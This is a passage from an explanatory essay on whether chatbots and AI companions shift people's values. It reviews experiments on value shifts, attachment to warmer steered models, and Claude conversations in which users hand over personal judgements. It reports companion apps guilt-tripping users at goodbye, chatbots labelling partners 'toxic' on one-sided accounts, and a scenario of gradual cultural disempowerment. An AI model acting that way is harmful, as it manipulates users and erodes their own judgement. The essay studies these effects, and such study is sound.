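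All these experiments measured opinions on particular issues. People can change their mind about an issue, such as basic income, without changing their values. The researchers also measured only the assistant's short-term effects.

### A chatbot told to take no side

Rahman and colleagues used Schwartz's questionnaire, and their chatbots had no side to argue for. They recruited 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas from Reddit. One person had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner preferred the city where they lived. Another was a young man whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third had arranged to move out of a home where he paid half the rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling.

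Each participant advised on all three dilemmas and filled in a different third of the questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

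After the conversations, people's priorities had shifted towards personal focus compared with the readers' priorities. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The ChatGPT difference is as large as if everyone had rated all three self-enhancement portraits one point higher. Most of the shift did come from self-enhancement. Concern for others fell relative to people's other values, but their actual ratings of it hardly changed.

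By the third dilemma, the differences between the chatbot users and the readers were close to zero. About a third of the narrowing came from the readers drifting a little towards personal focus, and the rest came from the chatbot users moving part of the way back. With only 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller remaining effect.

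The comparison group also read AI text, so the result estimates what a conversation adds to reading. The total effect of using AI could be larger or smaller. The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer, so some of the shift may have come from spending more time on someone else's problem.

It is unclear why all three chatbots had much the same effect. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that the output of commercial language models tends to reflect the values of Western, educated and rich societies, which give more weight to autonomy and achievement. That is plausible, but they do not report whether the chatbots emphasized personal considerations more than social ones. Another possible explanation is that in each dilemma, someone's own hopes conflict with the wishes or needs of people close to them, and discussing that person's situation at length may bring ambition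 to mind. Talking with a human friend might have the same effect, but the study had no group that did so.

The shift could matter even if it lasts only half an hour, since people often consult a chatbot just before making a decision. Participants' written advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. But the researchers did not score which course of action people recommended, so we don't know whether those who moved towards personal focus were more likely to tell the first person to take the job.

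### What would show that a value had moved

People generally moved in the direction a biased chatbot or assistant favoured, and the randomised experiments are strong evidence that AI caused this. The effects were often moderate to large, though a shift of one standard deviation in answers to moral dilemmas can't be compared directly with the same shift in value priorities. People can also fail to notice the influence, at least while writing.

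The effects that researchers still found after two weeks were on judgements of the same cases people had discussed. In the only one of these experiments to use a values questionnaire, with portraits that participants had not seen before, the effect was undetectable by the next task. We would expect this pattern if chatbots changed people's answers to particular questions but not their priorities. But Rahman and colleagues' chatbots were not trying to persuade anyone, and each person had one conversation instead of twenty, so the studies do not settle whether chatbots can change people's priorities. Lasting change also remains possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, that was designed to make people value helping others more, and its effects were still detectable four weeks later.

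A decisive experiment would begin by giving people the full questionnaire several weeks before they used a chatbot. Researchers would then randomly assign them to use no chatbot or one that favoured achievement, loyalty or neither. The chatbot groups would discuss the same range of subjects for months. Some months after they stopped using the chatbots, everyone would repeat the questionnaire, judge dilemmas they had never discussed, and make choices with real stakes, such as dividing money between themselves and a friend. It would be reasonable to say that people's values had changed if all three measures still differed in the direction the chatbot had favoured, but not if only their questionnaire answers did.

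Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, eight times as many as Rahman and colleagues had. Researchers would also have to spend months deliberately trying to change people's values. An ethics committee might more readily approve a study that assigned people to different commercial chatbots and measured whether the groups' values diverged.

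## Attachment to AI companions, and personal decisions handed to AI

A chatbot can change what its users want without arguing for anything. People who talk to one every evening may grow attached to it and come to want its company. Others may ask it what to do so often that they end up acting on its judgements instead of their own. Most experiments on AI persuasion test arguments, so they would miss both changes.

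Using AI for company is already common. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. Most of these users turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products sold as companions.

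### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

These 2,028 people then took part in an experiment on attachment. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a single language model behaved as if it wanted a relationship. At one extreme it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and confided in the user. At the other it was formal and impersonal.

The researchers used a *steering vector* to control how warm the model's replies were. While a language model works out a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. Using thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers found another list that made warm replies more likely when added to the model's own numbers, and cold replies more likely when subtracted. Adding or subtracting half of it had a weaker effect. Together with the unmodified model, this gave them five versions, ranging from cold to warm.

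Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Each participant talked to one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

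### More attachment, slightly less enjoyment

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the conversation was | 7.4 | The lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with the warm versions |
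| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with the warm versions |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 at the end | Not tracked weekly |

The last row comes closest to showing a change of preference. Researchers measured the intention before and after, and randomly assigned who got a warm version. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the intention a month later. In a second trial, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that their preferences about whom to confide in also shifted, even when they had not chosen the emotional support.

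Some of this may be learning. A person who has never confided in a chatbot has to guess what it is like, but after a month of doing it she no longer has to guess. If she found it better company than she expected, her intention to confide in one could rise even though she still wants the same things from company.

People got no discernible psychosocial benefit from the warmth. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact at the start and end of the month. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large benefit. Warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional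 health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting had begun to separate, with people growing more attached to something they enjoyed less. The averages move in that direction, but the separation is small. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points over the month. The gap between the warm and cold versions also narrowed because people came to like the cold ones more, but the warm ones were still rated higher at the end. The separation is much smaller than in the rats that worked for food without enjoying it more.

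The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. By itself, that figure means little, because wanting rose for about 68 per cent of people and liking fell for about 41 per cent, so we would expect 28 per cent to show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between the randomised groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had warm conversations about personal matters instead of cold ones about politics.

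There is also a problem with how the researchers measured wanting. Addiction research inferred wanting from what animals and people did, but this study relied mostly on what people said. Because the researchers paid participants to talk on a fixed schedule, nobody could show a stronger drive by coming back more often. The only behavioural test was an optional goodbye at the end, which took some of the participants' own time. Of those who finished the month, 44 per cent chose to say goodbye, well above the rate after a single conversation, but the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly on average.

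Even so, a company that trains a chatbot on ratings from single conversations will overestimate how much people will enjoy its warmth later, because warmth is most appealing at first. The company may also make people more attached to the chatbot without trying to. Attachment and the intention to seek companionship both peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about half strength (0.5), and the typical model released in 2025 already behaved as if it had a dose of about 0.3.

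### People who love an AI

Few people in a general sample would call a chatbot their partner. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Twelve also chose and annotated key moments from their chats.

Most thought the relationship had done them good. One woman with depression and anxiety said she felt steadier and took her medication more reliably. Another regarded her companion as practice for human relationships, and started college with the confidence to approach people she would otherwise have avoided. Others said they had learned to talk about being upset before it turned into anger. One man stopped his medication and therapy and considered this a benefit, but decisions like his worry Chen and Hiniker.

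Some of the same people wanted the relationship against their better judgement. Seven had broken up with their companions, and five went back. One woman called hers an addiction and said, "I know it's bad." She was still using it while trying to break away, a conflict between a first-order desire and a second-order one.

The relationships also changed what people wanted from other people. A man who had created his own companion came to want a human partner who was "a little more obedient", though he admitted this was unrealistic. A woman whose companion was her ideal type said she could now accept a marriage without love, because she felt she had already had the ideal relationship. Another woman had lost interest in talking to her boyfriend and didn't think it was much of a problem. But a woman whose companion played a possessive character learned that she did not want a possessive boyfriend.

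None of these people said a chatbot had argued them into the new preference. One chatbot at first argued against it, gently telling a woman to love someone in the real world. She kept declaring her love for it for three or four days, and eventually it agreed to be her partner.

Chen and Hiniker acknowledge that the interviews can't establish what the AI caused. The 16 participants were volunteers looking back on their own lives, and there was no comparison group. Many were lonely or unhappy in love beforehand. The woman who could accept a loveless marriage might have come to that view without the AI.

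In a larger study, *Measuring Love Toward AI*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a theory of human love styles into a 24-question scale and gave it to 899 adults in mainland China. Of these, 341 said they had been in a romance with an AI, and the rest answered about an imaginary one. Scores were highest for companionship, practical help and attraction to the AI's appearance, and lowest for love as a game. The researchers compared the two groups in one sample, where people who had been in an AI romance scored higher on companionship and selfless devotion, and lower on game-playing and possessiveness.

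People who have loved an AI seem to take such love more seriously than people who only imagine it. Higher scores for companionship and devotion also went with more emotional dependence on AI, though it is unknown which came first. The scale can't test the comparison to a drug, because when Li and colleagues selected the questions that worked best statistically, they dropped the ones about obsession and kept the ones about possessiveness. They also recruited through an online survey platform, so their results don't show that a third of Chinese adults have had an AI lover.

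### After the first month

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, for about a year. It found that sustained use of a companion predicted lower well-being because people had less contact with other humans, which is the displacement that critics of companions fear. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the researchers could only correct for that statistically. They also didn't assign people to use a companion, so some users may have turned to a chatbot and felt worse because their friendships were already fading for other reasons.

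Attachment may have good and bad effects in the same person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which users more attached to AI reported higher well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. If attachment causes that loss of clarity, it could also make it harder for people to tell which of their wants are their own. But a survey taken at one moment cannot establish the cause, and people who are unsure of themselves may attach more easily.

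Some evidence counts against the fear that AI companions are inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But commercial products may be harder to stop using than a researcher's chatbot. The same paper cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with tactics such as making them feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss. These tactics kept people engaged for longer.

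### Handing over the judgement

People can also let a chatbot decide for them without feeling any affection for it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

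Sharma and colleagues define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions at odds with their values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of such an outcome. They distinguish three kinds and illustrate them with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

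| Kind of potential | How it arises | What could go wrong with the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot may give the user a distorted view of the facts | The person comes to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements, or the understanding of their own values, to the chatbot | The person cares about the forest but yields to the view that economic needs come first |
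| Action distortion | The user leaves actions that express values to the chatbot | The person has it write a public comment, which does not reflect their position |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The other two kinds each occurred in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

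Personal subjects were much riskier. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, against around 5 per cent on health or on society and culture. For software development, the largest use of Claude, the figure was below 1 per cent. In the experiment on hidden political persuasion, the political topic rarely came up, but people raise their relationships with a chatbot themselves and ask for its judgement.

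In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, after hearing one side of the story. Users kept asking whether they were in the wrong, and rarely disputed the answer. In another group, users had Claude write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending. Users sent the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one.

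Some regretted it. They told Claude "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

Users nevertheless rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm above average, for all three kinds. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs of actual harm to someone's value judgements or actions. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained a model directly on these ratings would reward conversations that could harm users.

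How far this happens in practice is less clear. Sharma and colleagues tested a program of the kind used to score a model's answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers, picking the highest-scoring answers did not make disempowerment much more or less common, so the scoring did little to encourage such answers or to protect users from them.

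### What a transcript can show

The study offers much stronger evidence of potential harm than of actual harm. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, the category closest to the question of whether AI changes what people care about. Such cases are also the hardest to detect, because someone who has absorbed a chatbot's view of her marriage will experience it as her own and has no reason to complain.

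Sharma and colleagues treat their figures for actual harm as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never go back to tell the chatbot. This is reasonable, but regret is an uncertain sign of whether a message was the sender's own. A man whose scripted message got him blocked may say "it wasn't me" because it failed, even if it expressed what he felt at the time. If the same message had won him a girlfriend, he would probably have had no regrets, however little it reflected his feelings.

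The classification is also rough. The model's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, so this is a lenient test. In the separate test with 360 prompts, the grader sometimes judged two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot could improve its score by adding the phrase every time without making users any freer.

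Disempowerment potential also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. Claude changed over that period, but the group of people who chose to leave ratings may also have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

### When deferring is a considered choice

Most people think it sensible for patients to defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not harmful in itself. They use the example to explain what they mean by potential for disempowerment. A doctor's control over treatment and information creates a risk, which medical ethics tries to contain. But they also hold that each person must discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for a person's may disempower them even if the intention is good.

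A divorced father who knows that he writes cruel things when he is angry might have a chatbot draft every message to his former wife about the children, and send the drafts unchanged. A classifier would label him as a user who has handed over his personal messages. Yet he chose this arrangement when he was calm, he knows why he wants it, and the messages sound more like the father he wants to be than anything he would write himself. To tell him apart from the users with the romantic scripts, we would need to know how he came to rely on the chatbot and whether he would notice if it began to serve him badly, and the transcript of one conversation doesn't show either.

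Some evidence suggests that people do not defer to AI blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people took moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. But a fluent chatbot can usually produce a good justification for either choice. The paper also cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite the same study as finding no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from the advice.

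Repeatedly deferring to AI may also change the circumstances in which a person's later wants form. Sharma and colleagues call this compounding. A man who courts someone entirely with messages scripted by an AI may end up with a partner who was attracted to the AI's writing. He then has to keep asking for scripts or find out what she thinks of his own messages. Each scripted message affects him only a little, so no single transcript would reveal the problem.

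### Whether a whole culture could drift

If enough people hand enough of their personal decisions to AI, the effects may go beyond those individuals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole culture could drift away from human interests even if no AI system seizes power or tries to persuade anyone.

They think of ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. This competition is not directed toward human welfare, and harmful ideologies have often done well in it. Until now, though, every variant has needed people to hold it and pass it on. Variants that helped the people who held them, such as a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels, tended to spread with those people, while ruinous ones tended to disappear when the community failed. This loosely limited how harmful a culture could become.

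The limit weakens if AI systems produce most stories, advice and conversation, and also select and pass on much of it. A variant could then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce the same personality in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and it persisted partly because machines could copy it.

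Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to be one of the forces driving the change. Patience and affection are scarce among people, and a chatbot can supply as much as anyone asks for. They also expect cultural change to speed up, because software can try out huge numbers of variants and keep the ones that hold attention best. Societies took years to learn to resist spam and some kinds of online propaganda. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but people have much less say in how it develops. In the extreme one, culture operates mainly among AI systems, and people are a resource for it.

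This argument is about a possible future, and its weakest step is from machines producing variants to machines selecting them. While people still choose what to read and whom to talk to, variants have to appeal to them, even if a machine wrote every word. This protects people only to the extent that they choose well, and the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study are not reassuring about that.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies interpret new technology, argue over it and organise against it. He points to the machine-breaking Luddites and to the Hollywood writers who won rules on AI in 2023, and he expects Europe, China and the United States to diverge. This seems a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenario unfolds, but it is less reassuring, since he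 admits that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived.

Chen and Hiniker's interviews contain a small example of such resistance and its limits. Participants felt ashamed of their AI partners, watched videos that mocked people like them, and worried that friends would think they were crazy. One man whose friends strongly disapproved of AI tried to give up his companion, but he became lonely and went back to it, and he now lies to his friends.

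Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty for the whole argument. Culture forms people's values as well as reflecting them, and many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If AI largely produced a culture, people might end up with values that suited it perfectly, and they would not feel that their values had drifted. Kulveit and colleagues reply that we can still ask how different cultures affect human welfare. But people with different values may also disagree about what welfare is, so judging a culture this way requires a standard of welfare that does not come from that culture.

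## What makes a preference one's own

An outside cause alone can't make a preference someone else's, since the friend's invitation to the pottery class was also an outside cause. Philosophers who study autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, usually say it requires competence and authenticity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Competence includes abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and authenticity means that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own. The violinist is competent in all three versions of her story, so only her authenticity is in doubt.

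To apply the accounts, suppose that in every version she is now glad to prefer pottery and thinks, when calm, that it is a good use of her evenings. She never learned why her feed contained so many potters. Her chatbot did not lie to her, and the friend only wanted company.

### Wanting what one wants to want

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, collected in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for the answer in how a person's desires relate to one another. A person can want to have a certain desire, which is a second-order desire, without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take any. Frankfurt was interested in a stronger kind, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

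Frankfurt imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving and fights it, so when he gives in he acts against his will, even though he is literally doing what he wants. The second, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He cannot resist it either, but Frankfurt thought he had made the desire his own.

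By this standard, the violinist's love of pottery is her own in all three versions, because she wants it to guide her. If she opened the app every night wishing she still wanted to practise, she would be more like the unwilling addict.

This verdict does not depend on who caused the desire. Frankfurt considered a willing addict whose addiction someone else had deliberately caused, and concluded that both people might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment. So even if the violinist's new taste is entirely her own, the company that runs the feed may be to blame for how she got it.

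### What gives the higher desire its authority

A second-order volition is itself a desire, so we can ask what makes it a person's own. If the answer is a third-order desire, the same question arises again, and so on without end. Frankfurt saw this problem and replied that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no further question remains.

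Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, found this arbitrary because second-order desires only add contenders to a conflict, and a person could be as indifferent about which of those wins as the wanton is about his cravings. Watson looked instead to where a desire comes from. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking there is anything to be said for it, so he desires it but does not value it. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. She can step back from any one of them, but only by relying on others. If she gave up all of them at once, she would have no point of view left.

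Watson would also accept the love of pottery as the violinist's own in all three versions, since she thinks it worthwhile when she is calm. Her calm matters because he warned that some desires affect our judgement only while they last. He also observed that someone brought up to think divorce always wrong may still recoil from it after he stops seeing any reason to stay married. If the violinist's reluctance to sell her instrument was likewise left over from childhood drilling, Watson's account may imply that her old attachment to the violin did not reflect her values.

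The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that Frankfurt later defined a decisive commitment as one a person makes without reservation, when she sees no reason to keep deliberating. Stopping there is no more arbitrary than when someone stops checking a sum because she is sure of the result. She may be wrong, but that is true of any decision. Later still, Frankfurt appealed to satisfaction, which requires only that the person has no wish to change her current state. This avoids a regress because it requires no further attitude.

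In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters accepts that these ideas stop the regress but argues that identification is too strong a requirement and satisfaction too weak. This argument has some merit, since many people have reservations about desires that are plainly theirs, and someone may have no wish to change because she is exhausted. In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, Taylor objects to any account, like Frankfurt's, that rests on people's attitudes towards their own desires.

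It is also unclear what identifying with a desire involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it means merely acknowledging the desire, an addict can do that, but if it means approving of the desire, people would not own their faults. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, lectures given in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) allowed that people may accept a desire "in weary resignation" and still make it theirs. This explains how people can own their faults, but it also means that a user who resigns herself to the tastes her feed has given her makes them her own.

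### When an influence changes both levels

Watson wrote in his introduction to the 1982 collection that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives it assigns them, might well have the desires they want to have. He argued that Frankfurt's distinctions deal with compulsion but not with where second-order attitudes come from, and he admitted that his own account had the same gap. An influence that changes both what someone wants and her standards for judging her wants will leave her sincerely endorsing the result.

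This problem seems worse for chatbots than for feeds. A feed works mostly by showing people things, and if it leaves them watching what they wish they didn't want to watch, Frankfurt and Watson can both explain what has gone wrong. But the violinist's chatbot talked with her about whether practising was *worth it*. Conversations like that can directly influence her judgement of what is good, which Watson used to identify her real preferences.

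Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters because they partly cause them. Frankfurt replied in 2004 that what matters is whether a person takes responsibility for her attitudes now, whether or not she caused them. She can also renounce attitudes that she did cause. This view is attractive in ordinary life because it lets people make something of an upbringing they never chose. Its drawback is that the more thoroughly an influence changes someone, the less reason the view gives to object to the result.

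The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes another type of answer to this problem, on which a person governs herself only if her motives would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. The violinist would meet this condition if she would reconsider on finding that pottery hurt her back or that she missed her friends in the orchestra. A citizen of *Brave New World* whose motives no reason could change would not be governing himself, however happy he was. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which reasons a person ought to respond to, and someone who prefers pottery may see no reason to value Brahms.

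### How the preference arose

A different response is to include a desire's history in the test. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a person owns a desire only if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. She must be able to judge this without self-deception or impaired reflection. In later work, he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on how it arose.

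The difference matters for her love of music. Suppose her parents used threats to make her practise. She may resent the threats but be grateful for the music. She would have resisted the process, so her love of music fails the 1991 test, but it passes the later one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this kind of case as a difficulty for Christman, along with the case of someone who freely gives up her autonomy.

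In the version with the class, the violinist already knows how her love of pottery arose. If she found out the studio had paid her friend a commission, she would probably be annoyed with the friend but keep making pots. In the version with the feed, she might learn that a feedback loop had magnified a slight difference in what she watched. Some people would laugh at this, and others would want to go back to spending their evenings as they used to. If she learned that her chatbot had kept bringing up pottery because users rate encouraging conversations highly, she might feel used.

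Christman's test has the merit of making the verdict depend on the person who holds the preference, not on a philosopher's opinion of what she prefers. But she can't apply it without knowing how she came to have the preference, and users of feeds and chatbots seldom know this. The influence may also have changed her view of which influences are acceptable. Christman's condition about impaired reflection is meant to exclude such cases, but applying it requires a way to tell whether an influence has impaired her reflection or merely changed it.

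Alfred Mele tried to show that a person's history matters even when two people are psychologically alike. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he has psychologists find out what makes Ann so industrious, then has brainwashers give Beth the same values and remove the ones that compete with them. On reflection, Beth now endorses her working life just as Ann does, so Frankfurt has to give the same verdict on both.

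Mele thought that Ann's values were her own and that Beth's were not, because brainwashing had bypassed Beth's capacities to assess and revise her values and left her practically unable to shed the new ones. His condition for owning a value is negative, since it excludes one kind of history without requiring any particular other kind. Mele also held that autonomy requires beliefs that equip a person to deliberate well. A chatbot could therefore undermine someone's autonomy by deceiving them, even if it implanted no values.

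What the feed and the chatbot did was much milder than what happened to Beth. The feed did not remove the violinist's love of music, and she could have searched for a concert at any time. The chatbot gave her something to think about, even if it chose the subject selectively. Mele's condition therefore probably allows both, unless she could no longer shake off the pull of the app. The condition is a good test for brainwashing, but it is less helpful for weak influences that act every day for a year. Even in Beth's case, if she spent ten years with her new values and had real chances to reconsider them, it would become harder to deny that they were hers.

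### Nobody chose their upbringing

Ann got her values from her parents, teachers and genes, none of which she chose. If Beth does not own her values because other people installed them, it is hard to see how Ann owns hers. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys arguments built on cases like this. Proponents usually start with a manipulated person who seems unfree, then argue that if earlier causes determine everything, ordinary people do not differ from her in any way that matters.

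Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls incompatibilists, accept that conclusion. They hold that people do not govern themselves at all if causes beyond their control fully explain what they do. They may be right, but then the friend's invitation is no better than the feed in this respect, and we would need another explanation for why many people react to the two differently. Frankfurt could instead answer that Ann and Beth both own their values, because each endorses hers now.

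Defenders of a historical condition reply that upbringing and brainwashing work differently. A small child doesn't yet have the capacities that the brainwashers bypassed in Beth, and a decent upbringing helps to create them. The child can later use them to assess what her parents taught her, as many teenagers do. This seems the best reply, partly because it doesn't excuse every upbringing. An upbringing that left a child unable ever to question her attitudes would be much like brainwashing. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) discusses the related puzzle of how people can deliberately acquire values they don't yet have.

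### Sour grapes

People also stop wanting things because they can't have them. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences, wants that shrink to fit what is available. The frustration of wanting the impossible drives the change, which the person neither intends nor notices. Elster was criticising utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. A society could do well by that standard because its poorest members had stopped wanting what they had no hope of getting.

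Strictly speaking, the fox has changed his belief about how the grapes taste, which Elster distinguished from changing a preference. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his bosses fear his ability, which is a mistaken belief, or he may decide that the top job is not worth having, which changes what he wants.

He contrasted adaptive preferences with *character planning*, in which someone deliberately reshapes her desires, perhaps to be content with less. Both can produce the same desires, but the fox belittles what he can't have, while a person who plans her character is more likely to find new value in what she can have. Adaptive preferences also tend to reverse when the missing option returns. A preference someone forms by trying both options is more stable, because she has learned from the experience.

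Suppose the chatbot truthfully emphasized how slowly most adult players improve. The violinist lost hope, and some weeks later she came to believe she had never cared much about music. If an excellent teacher then offered her free lessons and her longing returned at once, her indifference was probably sour grapes. In the version with the class, she has tried both, so we would expect her to keep her preference despite the offer. The feed fits Elster's scheme less well, because it never put the violin out of reach and she didn't plan the change. Elster had no complete definition of autonomous wants that would settle whether her new preference counts as one.

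Adapting isn't always a failure. If arthritis had ended her playing, few people would think better of her for pining.

### Self-trust and servility

Philosophers who defend relational accounts say that whether a preference is someone's own depends on how other people treat her, as well as on what she thinks and feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason is that people need some self-respect and trust in their own judgement to form a point of view at all, and others can stop them from developing these. On stronger versions, a person who lives under someone else's control is not autonomous, even if she freely chose to live that way.

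A relational theorist would therefore ask how the year affected the violinist's confidence in herself. If she asked the chatbot every night how to spend her time, and by the end could no longer decide without it, her preference for pottery would be suspect even if each piece of advice was good. The class probably helped her confidence, since the people there could disagree with her and take her seriously. But a chatbot need not erode self-trust, and one of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed said she had gained confidence from hers. On this view, whether the preference is her own depends on an effect that researchers could try to measure, which is an advantage over accounts that rely on imagined brainwashers.

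Philosophers disagree about whether some wants are so servile that nobody could own them. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a view much like Frankfurt's, thought not, and said that an autonomous person could be a tyrant or a slave. The usual counterexample is Thomas Hill's "deferential wife", who gladly defers to her husband about where they live, whom they see and what she wears, because she thinks that is her proper role. Natalie Stoljar and others argue that no amount of reflection could make a preference like hers autonomous if it rests on oppressive ideas about women.

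The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection that autonomy would then belong only to people whose way of life a particular theorist finds acceptable. We normally let autonomous people make their own mistakes, so if we decide that the deferential wife is not autonomous, we may feel entitled to overrule her. That would be a poor way to help someone who defers too much. One reply is that a theory could include only a few modest values that all reasonable people could accept. Another is to not question her autonomy, and instead criticise how she came to have the preference, or the husband who benefits from it.

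No one in this dispute would object if the violinist had come to want to do pottery, but it would matter if she had come to want the chatbot to run her life. Some theorists would say that this second wish could not be her own, however happily she held it. That seems too quick, because people can have their own reasons for deferring to a chatbot. The divorced father has one write his messages so that he won't be cruel, and he defers to it only on that subject.

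### Recommendations and the authentic self

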